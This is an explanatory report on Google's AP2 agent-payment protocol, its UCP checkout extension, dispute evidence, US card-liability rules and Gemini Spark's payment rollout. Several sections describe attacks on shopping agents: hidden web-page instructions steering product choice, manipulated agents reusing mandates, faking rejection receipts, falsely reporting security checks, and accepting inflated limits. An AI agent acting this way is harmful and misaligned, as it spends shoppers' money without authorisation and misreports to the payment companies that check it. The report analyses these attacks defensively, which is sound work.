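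It works less well for tickets that aren't on sale yet, although Google used limited-run tickets to introduce human-not-present payments. AP2's documentation gives the example of two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to express, but "close to the main stage" isn't a product ID, and the seats may not have IDs when the shopper signs. The shop can require the shopper to come back and choose, but by then the tickets may have sold out.

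Neither checkout limit covers the delivery address. If hidden text on a web page caused the agent to send the shoes to a stranger, a $112.40 order could pass every mandate check in the example. The shop's or the bank's fraud systems might still stop it.

Other companies can define new limits, such as an approved address or a requirement that the tickets be refundable, but a shop must reject a mandate containing a limit its software doesn't recognise. This protects the shopper, because the shop can't ignore a condition, but it means a new limit is useful only at shops that have added support for it.

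A mandate also limits what an agent can buy, but the agent can still make a poor choice within those limits. A manipulated agent could choose needless express delivery for $11.99, bringing the total to $119.99 and costing the shopper $7.59 more than the $112.40 order. AP2's developers say the checks ensure that the worst outcome is "strictly bounded".

### Using the same permission twice

The shopper wants one pair of running shoes, but the open mandates remain valid for the rest of the 48 hours, and the agent still has the key to use them. A manipulated agent could open five checkouts for the same shoes and sign closed mandates for each. Each order would cost $112.40, within the $120 limit, but the five would total $562.

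The hashes don't prevent this, because each closed mandate correctly refers to its own order and to a genuine open mandate. Instead, AP2 requires that after presenting an open mandate, the agent not present another until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. In the $124.10 example, the rejection lets the agent try again with cheaper delivery. After the successful $112.40 order, the agent has no rejection, so it must stop.

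This rule binds the agent, which AP2's developers regard as a possible attacker, so someone else needs to be able to notice if the agent breaks it. The specification includes two safeguards.

The first is inside the agent's own software. The language model shouldn't have direct access to the agent's key. It can send a closed mandate to be signed by a separate program with fixed rules, and that program can refuse if an earlier attempt is still unresolved. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* lists preventing double spending among the agent's tasks. The software must also protect the receipts from the language model, which could otherwise produce a fake rejection.

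The security page assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. This is probably a mistake, since the advice elsewhere is to let fixed code control the key.

The other safeguard is with the payment companies. Under the specification, credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates or cancel tokens they have already issued, which means they are allowed to but don't have to. Detecting a breach is therefore left to payment companies, which can choose not to check.

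The credential provider is best placed to do so, because all five payment requests for the shoes would normally pass through it and contain the same open Payment Mandate. It could store the hash of each open mandate it accepts and reject any later request that contains the same mandate. If the shopper had allowed cards from two credential providers, however, each would receive only some of the requests.

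A shop could recognise repeated mandates in its own orders, but it can't see orders at other shops. AP2 doesn't list merchants among the companies that may reject overlapping mandates. A shopper can reduce the risk by naming one shop and one card and setting a short expiry, but none of these limits guarantees a single purchase.

Following the rule can also make the shopper miss a purchase, though that is better than paying twice. If the connection fails after the agent submits an order, the agent may not receive a receipt. It then can't tell whether the order went through, and the rule forbids a new attempt.

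AP2 recommends that agents notify shoppers about purchases, even when acting alone, and let them manage their active mandates. Version 0.2 does not cover managing mandates through an outside wallet or browser, so a shopper who cancels a task in the agent's app depends on that app to stop using the mandate.

### AP2 inside a UCP checkout

The AP2 extension to UCP lets a shop accept an order that the agent places by itself. A shop declares support by listing the extension in its profile. The extension was called `dev.ucp.shopping.ap2_mandate` in UCP's April release and is called `dev.ucp.common.payment.ap2_mandate` in the August release. Because the shop and the agent match capabilities by name, a company that updates its profile but keeps the old name would lose the extension and fall back to the basic checkout, which the agent can't finish alone.

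When both sides support AP2, the shop signs every version of the checkout. To complete the order, the platform sends the two mandates in different fields, as in this shortened version of UCP's sample:

```json
{
  "payment": {
    "instruments": [
      {
        "handler_id": "gpay_1234",
        "type": "card",
        "credential": {
          "type": "PAYMENT_GATEWAY",
          "token": "payment token containing the Payment Mandate"
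        }
      }
    ]
  },
  "ap2": {
    "checkout_mandate": "signed Checkout Mandate"
  }
}
```

The Checkout Mandate contains the complete checkout, including the shop's signature. The shop verifies that signature and compares the ID, items and totals with its current records. It passes the token to its payment company, which checks the Payment Mandate inside.

The Payment Mandate therefore travels through the shop, although it is meant for the payment companies. If the shop can read the token, it may learn that the shopper was willing to pay $120. The shop has already signed the $112.40 price by then, so it can't raise the price of this order, but it could remember the limit for the next one.

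Mandates also need a standard data format. Two systems can store the same order with its fields in a different sequence, which would change its hash. UCP therefore requires both sides to put the data into a fixed format before they sign it. Ordinary UCP requests don't need this step because the recipient checks them immediately, whereas somebody may have to check a mandate months later, after several companies have stored and forwarded it.

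UCP defines seven error codes for problems with mandates. For instance, `mandate_expired` would apply if the agent ordered the shoes after 50 hours, and `mandate_scope_mismatch` if it sent a mandate for a different checkout. None covers an order that breaks one of the shopper's limits, such as an order for the wrong shoe size.

The extension also has no field for AP2's receipts. AP2 requires the shop to return a Checkout Receipt whether it accepts or rejects the mandate, and the rule against reuse depends on rejections. Companies that combine the two protocols would have to agree on another way to send the receipts.

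### Cards, x402 and planned payment types

AP2's developers say the mandates can work with any payment method, but the documentation doesn't cover every method equally:

| Payment type | Status in AP2's documentation |
|---|---|
| Credit and debit cards | Supported, with sample code for both modes |
| Cryptocurrency through x402 | Sample code for purchases while the shopper is away, with closer alignment still planned |
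| E-wallets | Planned |
| Real-time bank transfers, such as UPI in India and PIX in Brazil | Planned |
| Digital currencies more generally | Planned |

AP2 supported cards first because it started with "pull" payments, in which the shop requests money from the shopper's account. In a "push" payment, such as a bank transfer, the shopper's side sends the money. The credential provider would start the transfer instead of issuing a token for the shop to charge, and the shop would have to confirm that the money had arrived.

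Version 0.2 already includes some of the groundwork for bank transfers. The Payment Mandate has a field for the company that starts the transfer, and one of its examples lists a UPI account as an allowed payment method. But a field for a payment method doesn't mean shoppers can use it. AP2's samples replace real payment companies with simulated ones, so developers can test a complete purchase, including the mandates and receipts, without moving money.

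## When the agent buys the wrong thing: fraud, errors and disputes

Suppose the shopper in the last section told the agent to buy size 9 running shoes, but the box contains size 8 and the shop refuses a refund. AP2's records can show who made the mistake in some versions of this dispute:

| Size in the shopper's mandate | Size in the shop's signed order | Size in the box | What the evidence shows |
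|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 8 | The shop sent a different shoe from the one it promised |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | The shop accepted an order outside the shopper's limits |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | The shop did what the mandate allowed |

In the last row, the agent wrote down the wrong size and the shopper didn't notice it on the approval screen. The mandates contain the terms the shopper signed, but not the conversation in which the shopper asked for size 9. Showing which size was in the box also requires other evidence, such as a photograph.

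### Checking the records

AP2 sets out five checks for a dispute:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate as the shop should have done, including the signatures and the limits on shops and products.
2. Recalculate the hash of the shop's signed order from the order itself.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt refers to this Checkout Mandate.
4. Confirm that the Payment Mandate belongs to the same order.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt refers to this Payment Mandate.

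If all five succeed, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the shopper and each company saw. AP2's developers expect someone at the card network to compare this evidence with the shopper's complaint.

The list doesn't fully cover overcharges, because step 4 uses the payment processor's rules, which don't include the credential provider's check of the amount against the shopper's limit. Anyone investigating a charge above $120 would have to add that check.

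The shoe mandates expire after 48 hours, but a shopper may not see the charge until the next card statement. The investigator would then have to check whether the mandate was valid on the day of the purchase, using the public keys from that day. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues warn in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) that a company may have replaced its keys since then without keeping a record of the old ones.

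### What the specification leaves out

AP2 doesn't define a dispute procedure, a deadline for complaints or a minimum period for storing evidence. It also doesn't require anyone to hand the evidence over. It only lists who may be able to supply it:

| Evidence | Possible sources |
|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate and receipt | The shopping agent, the merchant |
| Payment Mandate and receipt | The shopping agent, the credential provider, the card network, the payment processor |

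The shopper isn't on either list and may have to rely on the company behind the agent, which has its own interest in the outcome if the agent made the mistake. AP2's developers say an automatic way to request the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, but version 0.2 doesn't include one. With such a function, the payment company could send the `transaction_id` from the Payment Mandate, and the shop or agent would return the matching record.

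Companies also have to keep the mandates in their original encoded form, because the investigator may not be able to reproduce the hashes from a readable copy. When a shop uses AP2 through UCP, there is no standard field for receipts, as noted in the last section, so the investigator might not have the document needed for step 3.

Aviv and colleagues identify two more gaps. A company might delete dispute evidence to comply with a data deletion requirement. On a marketplace, the signed order may name only the marketplace, even if a smaller seller set the price and shipped the goods.

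Even with a complete set of records, the question of who bears the loss remains open, as the first section explained.

### What Verifiable Intent adds

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google to work alongside AP2, is a framework for authorising and controlling an agent's actions. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, described it as "a shared record of user intent" that the whole payments industry could rely on.

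A shared record could help a bank see what the shopper had authorised without first collecting documents from several companies. It wouldn't solve the size 8 problem, because the record would contain the same wrong instruction.

The FIDO Alliance's payments working group is reviewing the framework alongside AP2, but the alliance's April announcement does not require banks to accept the record as proof or refund shoppers based on it.

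### Four purchases that go wrong

| Problem | Do the signatures prevent it? | Do they reveal it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| A charge above the limit | Yes, if the payment companies make the required checks | Yes |
| An altered or stolen mandate | Mostly, but reuse remains a risk | Usually, if the companies compare their records |
| An unwanted purchase within the limits | No | No |
| An agent misled by text on a web page | Only if the order breaks a limit | They show what the agent bought, but not why |

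#### A charge above the limit

If a single purchase exceeds the signed limit, the credential provider should refuse to release a payment token, as it did for the $124.10 order in the last section. If it released one by mistake, comparing the signed amount with the signed limit would show the breach.

Limits that cover several purchases are harder to enforce. Suppose a shopper sets a total budget of $100, and the agent has spent $40 when it places two $48 orders at the same moment. If the credential provider checks both orders before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $88, although together they bring it to $136.

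*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists this weakness among seven already publicly known AP2 problems. The usual solution is to check and update the total in one step, so the second order can't use an outdated figure.

#### An altered or stolen mandate

The signatures and hashes described in the last section stop a thief from altering a mandate or using it for another order. The main remaining risks are repeated use of a mandate and software that skips a check.

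In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, four researchers at eBay (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) simulated using a mandate repeatedly and using it in the wrong context. They compared two verification programs and used no language models. The first checked only the mandate's signature and expiry date. The second also checked that the mandate matched the task, agent and merchant, and that nobody had used it before.

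The first program stopped none of the attacks because the researchers had left the relevant checks out of it. The second program stopped all of them, including in a test with 5,000 requests. Verification with the extra checks took an average of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. The study tested the checks only in a simulation, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a real payment company.

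According to Aviv and colleagues, the eBay study examined AP2 version 0.1. Version 0.2 would change part of the result, because its hashes tie each approval to one order. It doesn't fully prevent an approval from being reused, since payment companies still don't have to check for reuse.

Jiang and colleagues analyzed AP2 and three other payment protocols with Tamarin, a program that checks whether any sequence of steps in a model of a protocol can break a security rule. They assumed that an attacker could intercept, change and resend messages, and that the agent was untrusted. The analysis involved no language model. Across 86 cases, they found 40 new problems, ten of them in AP2.

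They confirmed two of the AP2 problems in its software kit, which developers can use to build their own systems:

- One function could accept a Payment Mandate for the wrong final order if the developer left out an optional value. When the researchers supplied the value, the function rejected the mandate.
- If merchant IDs were blank, the software compared names and websites instead and could accept the wrong merchant. AP2 requires an ID for every merchant, yet its own examples of approved merchants leave it out.

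The study gives no AP2 version number, but its model uses the Checkout and Payment Mandates from version 0.2, so moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is unlikely to fix these problems. The researchers caution that their count doesn't represent proven weaknesses in live payment systems, where other checks might stop an attack.

Signatures also can't show that the person using a card is its owner. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a fraudster with a stolen card number ran their own shopping agent. Google's sample software let the agent supply unsigned information about the risk of fraud, so the agent could falsely report that the cardholder had passed an extra security check. The researchers recommend that payment companies accept such information only if a trusted source has signed it.

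#### A purchase within the limits that the shopper didn't want

In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a shopper wants a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant persuades the agent that the purchase may need a limit of $80 to cover costs at checkout. The agent puts $80 in the open mandate and doesn't restrict which shop may receive the money. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as headroom, and the shopper accepts.

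The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid and the price is within the limit, so AP2 neither prevents the purchase nor marks it as an error. The evidence now helps the merchant, who can show that the shopper approved a limit of $80.

The researchers propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum and warn the shopper if the payment could go to any shop. Fixed code should also reject a maximum above the shopper's original limit. This requires the software to record the $50 limit before the agent can change it.

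Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol may leave less evidence of the original request, because it dropped the plain-language description in version 0.1's Intent Mandate. An investigator could have compared that description with the order, although the description might also have reflected the agent's misunderstanding of the request.

#### An agent misled by text on a web page

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether hidden instructions in a product description could influence a shopping agent. They built a system of four AI agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. The tests used invented data, with ten trials for each condition:

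| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal product descriptions | No irrelevant product ranked first in any trial |
| A description containing hidden instructions | The attacker's product ranked first in 10 of 10 |
| A user trying to obtain another customer's data | The system exposed the data in 2 of 10 |

In six of the ten trials with hidden instructions, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's request. The signatures couldn't prevent this because the agent chose a product before anyone signed.

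The samples are small, so with two failures in ten trials, the true rate of data exposure could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. The study also tested only one model, which is now old, so a current shopping agent might do better or worse.

The researchers tested version 0.1 with the shopper present. Under version 0.2, the effect would depend on when the agent read the hidden text:

- **Before the shopper signs:** the agent could put the attacker's product in the mandate. The shopper would have to notice it on the approval screen.
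- **After the shopper signs:** the agent could still prefer the attacker's product, but the shop should reject an order for anything the mandate doesn't list.

Version 0.2 doesn't clearly prevent the data exposure either. It requires fixed code to check mandates, but the system in this test revealed stored customer data before the payment stage. The company holding the data needs its own access controls, outside the language model.

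### No complete public system to test

Aviv and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, did the broadest study of version 0.2. They found no complete public AP2 system, so they built a test system with five arrangements of agents, merchants and tools.

They listed 48 threats and scored each out of 10. The score is the average of a general security score and a score for risks specific to AI agents, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks had worked only in demonstrations. For misleading text that reaches the agent before the shopper signs, the calculation was:

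(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Eight threats scored 7.0 or more, which counts as high, in at least one arrangement, and five demonstrations covered all eight. In one, an agent checked a shop's AP2 support too loosely and connected to an impostor using version 0.1, so the purchase lost the newer protections. An agent can avoid this by requiring an exact match and refusing to fall back to the older version.

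The scores measure how serious a threat would be without safeguards, not how likely it is. Eight other experts rated a sample of 25 threats and matched the original rater's severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement suggests the scoring is consistent, but it can't show how many attacks would get past a bank's fraud systems.

The researchers also built a scanner that looks for these threats in a company's software. On their own test system, it found 50% to 100% of the threats, depending on the arrangement. Software that passes the scan could therefore still have serious weaknesses.

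### Evidence without a refund

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August 2026), Aashis Luitel argues that accurate records may still fail to resolve a dispute. In his example, a person asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

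Luitel calls for five things:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to that task
- a link between the different companies' records
- a check before each action
- records that reveal later changes

AP2 covers much of this list. In the shirt example, the shopper never approved a purchase, so the agent would have no mandate to show. A shop and a credential provider that required one should refuse the order. But an agent could still buy the shirt through an ordinary checkout if the shopper had given it access to a store account weeks earlier.

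AP2 can stop some purchases an agent makes without the shopper's approval before any money moves, so the article's headline, which calls AP2 "no help" in these cases, is too broad. The headline is closer to the truth once the payment has gone through, because AP2 gives the shopper no right to a refund and makes nobody responsible for investigating.

AP2's developers promise supporting evidence rather than a refund, but in one passage they write that "there can be no ambiguity regarding transaction accountability". Version 0.2 does not meet that more ambitious goal. It can show that a shopper approved an $80 limit, but not whether the shopper, the agent's provider or the merchant should pay for the misunderstanding behind that approval.

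The records can still help a shopper use rights that exist elsewhere. AP2's sample order for a $199 pair of sneakers includes "30-day returns" in the part the shop signs. If the shop later denied offering returns, the shopper could point to the signed order.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. The bill would not address refunds, and Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved in a purchase.

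### US rules on unauthorised charges

US law limits what a cardholder owes after fraud, but the rules assume that a person or an organisation used the card. Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements the Truth in Lending Act, caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A charge is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit from it.

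A thief's purchase clearly meets this test, but a purchase by the shopper's own agent may not, because the shopper gave the agent some authority. The official commentary on Regulation Z covers a similar case, in which a cardholder lends a card to a relative or coworker who spends more than agreed. The cardholder is liable for those charges until they tell the issuer that the other person may no longer use the card.

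A bank could argue that an agent is like the relative, so the shopper must pay for its mistakes. There are at least two possible replies:

- Regulation Z defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might treat the agent as the shopper's tool or look to the company that runs it.
- A relative's spending limit is usually private, whereas AP2 gives the limit to the payment companies. If a credential provider approved $124.10 despite a signed limit of $120, the shopper could argue that the agent had no apparent authority for that payment.

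Neither argument helps much with the $80 camera, because the shopper signed the higher limit.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards. It generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unclear whether this rule covers an AI agent with a mandate or a payment token. If it does, a shopper who notices a faulty agent should tell the bank as well as cancel the task in the agent's app.

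#### When the goods are wrong

A credit card customer can also dispute some charges that they did authorise. Under Regulation Z, billing errors include charges for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The customer must normally write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the complaint.

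This could help when the shop promised size 9 and sent size 8, but it is less useful when the signed order was for size 8, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

Chargebacks are a separate process under the card networks' rules. Accepted reasons include fraud, missing goods and goods that don't match their description. The merchant can submit evidence in reply, and a valid Checkout Mandate could help answer a claim that the customer never approved the order.

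A shop that verifies every mandate correctly could still lose a chargeback, because AP2 has no rule of its own that moves fraud losses to the issuing bank. Card network rules usually do that after a successful check with 3-D Secure, described earlier, but the network would have to decide that a mandate deserves similar protection.

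## Gemini Spark: payment by Google's own agent

Gemini Spark is an AI agent that works in the background on tasks such as sorting email or planning a trip. In May 2026 Google named it as the first of its own products that would use AP2. On 17 November Google enabled the agent to pay and said that its purchases use the protocol. The agent asks for approval before every purchase, whereas in May Google had described an agent that would buy as soon as the shopper's conditions were met.

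### Who could use Spark during 2026

The first users were testers and subscribers to AI Ultra, a plan that starts at $100 a month. Google then widened access in stages. *Release Notes* (Google, 2026) and *What's new for Gemini Spark* (Google, 2026) give the dates, and *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) is the source for the final stage.

| Date | Who gained access | Where Spark was still unavailable |
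|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Testers, with adult AI Ultra subscribers in the US to follow within weeks | All other countries |
| 17 June | Users in most countries that have the Gemini app | Australia, Canada, the European Economic Area (EEA), Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK |
| 14 July | AI Ultra subscribers, in every language the Gemini app supports | The EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland, the UK |
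| 16 July | US subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan, in English | No change |
| 17 November | Free users in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India | The six free countries include none of the places excluded in July |

Sharma (2026) reported in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* that the July expansion started on the 24th, so some subscribers may have waited a week or more.

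*Gemini 'Task' redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reports that Google merged Spark into the main Gemini chat in October. Users now switch from "Chat" to "Task" in the app, and Google now calls the feature Tasks in Gemini.

Payment is available to far fewer people than the rest of the feature. Google offers it only in English, to adults in the US with personal accounts, according to the copy of its release notes in Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026). For example, a free user in Japan can ask the agent to plan a trip but can't have it pay for anything.

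### Buy for Me

Google already had a feature, Buy for Me, that could buy a product after a price drop. It has been available in Search and the Gemini app in the US since November 2025, according to *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (Chen, 2026). The shopper picks a product and sets a target price, and Google watches for it. According to Google's help page, an agent then buys the product with the shopper's chosen Google Pay card and sends updates by email and notification.

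Accounts differ on how the shopper consents. Chen writes that Google completes the purchase automatically once the price and other conditions are met. But when Google first presented the feature in May 2025, the shopper received a price alert, confirmed the details and pressed "Buy for me". Google may have since removed the confirmation step, or Chen may have left it out.

In either case, the consent differs from an AP2 mandate because the shopper gives it only to Google. Suppose a shopper sets a target price of $120 for $150 headphones. Google has the target price, but the shop receives only an order and a payment. If Google's software mistakenly bought the headphones at full price, neither the shop nor the bank would have a signed limit to compare with the charge. Under AP2, the $120 limit would be in a mandate that the payment companies could check.

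Buy for Me probably didn't use AP2 when it launched. In May 2026, six months later, Google was still promising to "begin bringing AP2 to Google products".

### Card payments through Visa and Mastercard tokens

Woodward's example of a purchase in November was a USB-C charger. Gemini compared several models, asked about wattage and color, found a code that saved $10 and paid through Google Pay. With invented prices, such a purchase would run as follows:

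1. The shopper describes the charger and sets a limit of $30.
2. Gemini finds one for $35 and applies the $10 code. With $2 of tax, the total is $27. Gemini fills in the checkout and sends the shopper an itemized summary.
3. The shopper taps to approve the order and confirms it on their device.
4. Google Pay supplies a virtual card number that works for a single purchase. The shop never receives the real number.
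5. The shop's payment company sends the virtual number and the $27 charge to Visa or Mastercard. The network finds the real card behind the number and asks the issuing bank to authorise the payment.
6. After the purchase, the virtual number can't pay for anything else.

Step 5 is how card tokens normally work. Google outlines the other steps in its release notes.

The single-use number protects the shopper in two ways. A thief who later steals the shop's records can't spend anything with it. And if hidden text on a web page causes Gemini to order a second charger, the first number won't pay for it. Gemini would need a new one, which Google Pay is supposed to supply only after the shopper approves again.

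But a single-use number doesn't by itself limit the amount charged. If the shop charged $72 instead of $27, the bank would see a valid number and might well approve the payment. To stop it, the network or the bank would need to know the approved total. Shoppers can set a "hard spending cap", according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), but Google doesn't say in its release notes which company enforces it. If only Gemini enforces it, the cap can stop the agent from placing an expensive order but can't stop a shop from overcharging.

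Gemini Spark supported Visa and Mastercard first, with American Express "coming soon", according to Owen (2026) in *What free Gemini Tasks means for your workday*. Newsroom America lists all three networks without that distinction. Google's older virtual card feature, for people who fill in online checkouts themselves, is available for eligible Capital One, American Express and Discover cards and some Visa cards. A card that works with that feature won't necessarily work with the agent.

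Tokens also suit the card networks. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October that Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenized versions of their users' chosen cards. This lets users keep their rewards and keeps the payment on Mastercard's network.

### Is AP2 in use?

According to Google, Gemini's purchases go through AP2. Newsroom America, Owen, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, report this too, but all three rely on Woodward's post, so they amount to one source. In its release notes from the same day, Google describes the price limit, the approval and the virtual card without mentioning AP2.

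It is less clear whether Gemini produces the signed mandates central to the protocol. Google promised "tamper-proof digital mandates" in May, but the November release notes don't mention them. The three reports describe tokens and spending caps but not who signs or checks a mandate.

Whether Visa and Mastercard receive a mandate is also unconfirmed. Newsroom America names both as Google's partners but quotes neither on this point. Mastercard's support for tokens doesn't show that it receives a mandate, because a network can process a token without a mandate.

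The Checkout Mandate, which goes to the shop, is the harder of the two to put into use because the shop needs software that can read it. The AP2 extension to UCP is one way to provide that software, but Google said in November that it would integrate UCP into Gemini next, so the agent evidently wasn't using the extension yet. An ordinary shop website would have received a card payment and no mandate. AP2 most likely began on the payment side, between Google and the card networks, with few or no shops checking mandates.

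Google also fills several of AP2's roles here. It runs the shopping agent, holds the cards in Google Pay, and shows the shopper the approval screen. If nobody else checks the mandate, Google is verifying its own record of what the shopper approved. A check by the card network or the shop would add independent evidence, which would matter most in a dispute over a mistake by Gemini.

### Approval for every purchase

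Spark can search while the shopper is away, but according to Google's release notes, "nothing is purchased without your go-ahead". In AP2's terms, every purchase is human-present, even if the shopper set the price limit days earlier.

Owen notes that users can mark routine actions as "Always allow". Google doesn't list purchases among these actions, and the rule in the release notes doesn't permit the setting for them.

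In May, Google left it unclear whether Spark would ask for approval before making a purchase. Techlicious reported that it would ask permission before spending money, but Google wrote in its Universal Cart announcement that "the agent only makes the purchase when your criteria are met", and didn't mention a final approval. The November version asks for permission before spending money.

The extra step reduces the benefit to the shopper. Google suggests using the agent to watch for restocks, but a sold-out console that comes back at 3 am may sell out again before the shopper wakes up at 7. Limited-run tickets, Google's example for human-not-present payments, would have the same problem.

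In return, the shopper can catch mistakes, such as the wrong shoe size, before paying, but only if the summary is accurate. AP2 requires that fixed code display the terms, but Google doesn't say in its release notes whether Gemini's language model writes the summary.

Google describes some defenses against misleading text on web pages. It runs each task on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) reserved for one user's account, and it uses filters to check the pages Gemini reads for hidden instructions. These measures only reduce the risk. Woodward conceded that Google had not eliminated all of the agent's mistakes.

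#### What counts toward the limit

Shoppers set a maximum price for an item when they start a task, and they can have the agent reorder household staples within a budget. The release notes give no upper limit on that budget. They also leave open whether it includes tax and delivery, which can decide whether an order goes ahead. Suppose a shopper sets a limit of $60 for coffee pods that cost $56, with $3.50 of tax and $5 for delivery:

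56 + 3.50 + 5 = $64.50

The pods are within the limit, but the order total exceeds it. An AP2 Payment Mandate would avoid this ambiguity because its limit applies to the whole payment. With Gemini, the shopper has to check the total in the summary.

### Where Spark can complete a purchase

Google's release notes don't list any shops that accept the agent's payments. The retailers Google announced for Universal Cart may not accept them, since the cart uses UCP, which the agent didn't use in November.

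Gemini can sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved with Google. It also connects to more than 60 apps, including the grocery service Instacart, but it can't necessarily pay in them. It won't give out card details when it phones a business, so it can't pay for an order by phone. Rijo notes that Gemini sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, points out that Amazon has blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines has announced restrictions on AI agents. Amazon's block applies to another company's agent, so it doesn't show that Gemini can't shop there. But an agent can't use a valid card token on a site that won't let it reach the checkout. Google says it is working with major websites and security companies to help the web adapt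 to AI agents.

### The limits Google described in May

| What Google described in May | What it offered in November |
|---|---|
| The shopper names the brands the agent may buy | The shopper can ask for a brand, but Google doesn't describe a separate brand limit |
| The shopper names the products | The shopper sets the item when starting a task |
| The shopper sets how much the agent may spend | The shopper sets a maximum price or a budget |
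| The agent buys when a purchase meets these terms | The agent prepares the purchase and waits for approval |
| The shopper and the merchant have the same record for returns | The shopper gets receipts and tracking in Google Wallet |

A brand limit would matter more if the agent could buy without the shopper's approval. A shopper who has asked for Duracell batteries can now reject another brand when they see the summary. Without that check, the shop or a payment company would have to enforce the limit. Version 0.2 of AP2 has no standard brand limit for them to check, so the mandate would have to list each acceptable Duracell product by its ID.

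The receipts in Google Wallet also provide less than the shared record that Google promised. They can show what the shopper bought and what it cost. To prove that the agent broke a $30 limit, the shopper would also need a record of the limit, preferably one that the merchant or the bank could verify without relying on Google.

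## Which merchants and payment companies signed on

Dozens of companies have put their names to UCP or AP2, but they have promised very different things. Walmart sells through Google's checkout and has no seat on UCP's Tech Council, which votes on changes to the protocol. Amazon has a seat but keeps outside shopping agents off its own store. This table sorts the companies by what they committed to, so some appear more than once:

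| Commitment | Companies |
|---|---|
| Checkout from Universal Cart, named by Google at the US launch | Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair, "many Shopify merchants" |
| The same checkout, announced in May but not named at launch | Fenty, Steve Madden |
| Development of UCP's first version | Etsy, Google, Shopify, Target, Walmart, Wayfair |
| Seat on UCP's Governing Council | Google, Shopify, Stripe |
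| Seat on UCP's Tech Council | Amazon, Etsy, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Shopify, Stripe, Target, Wayfair |
| Seat on UCP's Payments Technical Council | Adyen, Ant International, Coinbase, Global Payments, Google, PayPal, Shopify, Stripe |
| Public endorsement of UCP in January 2026 | Adyen, American Express, Best Buy, Flipkart, The Home Depot, Macy's, Mastercard, Stripe, Visa, Zalando and others |
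| Support for AP2 at its launch in September 2025 | More than 60 organisations, including Adyen, American Express, Coinbase, Etsy, Mastercard, PayPal, Salesforce and Worldpay |

### The retailers Google named in May

In May, Google said shoppers would "soon" be able to try the new checkout at six large retailers and at Shopify merchants "such as Fenty and Steve Madden". Rijo reports that at the October launch, Google named the same six retailers "and many Shopify merchants". According to Google, six of the eight merchants it had named in May were therefore live. Its launch list doesn't show whether Fenty and Steve Madden were among the Shopify merchants.

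The Steve Madden handbag in Google's launch example doesn't show that the brand has adopted UCP. Ganapathy, the Google executive who announced the launch, told Modern Retail (2026) that retailers don't have to do anything for shoppers to add their products to the cart, and need UCP only if they want the smoother checkout. A shopper can therefore save a handbag from a shop that doesn't use UCP, but would presumably have to buy it on the shop's website.

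The evidence is strongest for Target and Walmart, which have offered checkout in Gemini and AI Mode since January. Walmart's version can draw on a customer's online and in-store purchases if the customer uses a Walmart membership or the Walmart app, according to PPC Land (2026).

Wayfair was already working with Google's shopping agents in November 2025, when it joined Chewy, Quince and some Shopify sellers in a feature Google calls agentic checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). Google's agent fills in the checkout on the merchant's own website, so Chewy's and Quince's participation isn't evidence that they support UCP.

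Google's October list doesn't show which retailers accept Google Pay inside Google and which only receive the items on their own sites. The launch post gives no merchant fees or terms. Some e-commerce and technology executives told Modern Retail that the cart could conflict with retailers' investments in their own shopping platforms.

### Endorsements and AP2's launch partners

More than 20 companies, including Best Buy, Macy's and The Home Depot, endorsed UCP when Google introduced it in January. Google did not name any of those three retailers as a checkout partner in May or October. They may be building a connection or may have joined without an announcement.

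An endorsement costs a card network even less, because it could process payments from a UCP checkout without having endorsed UCP.

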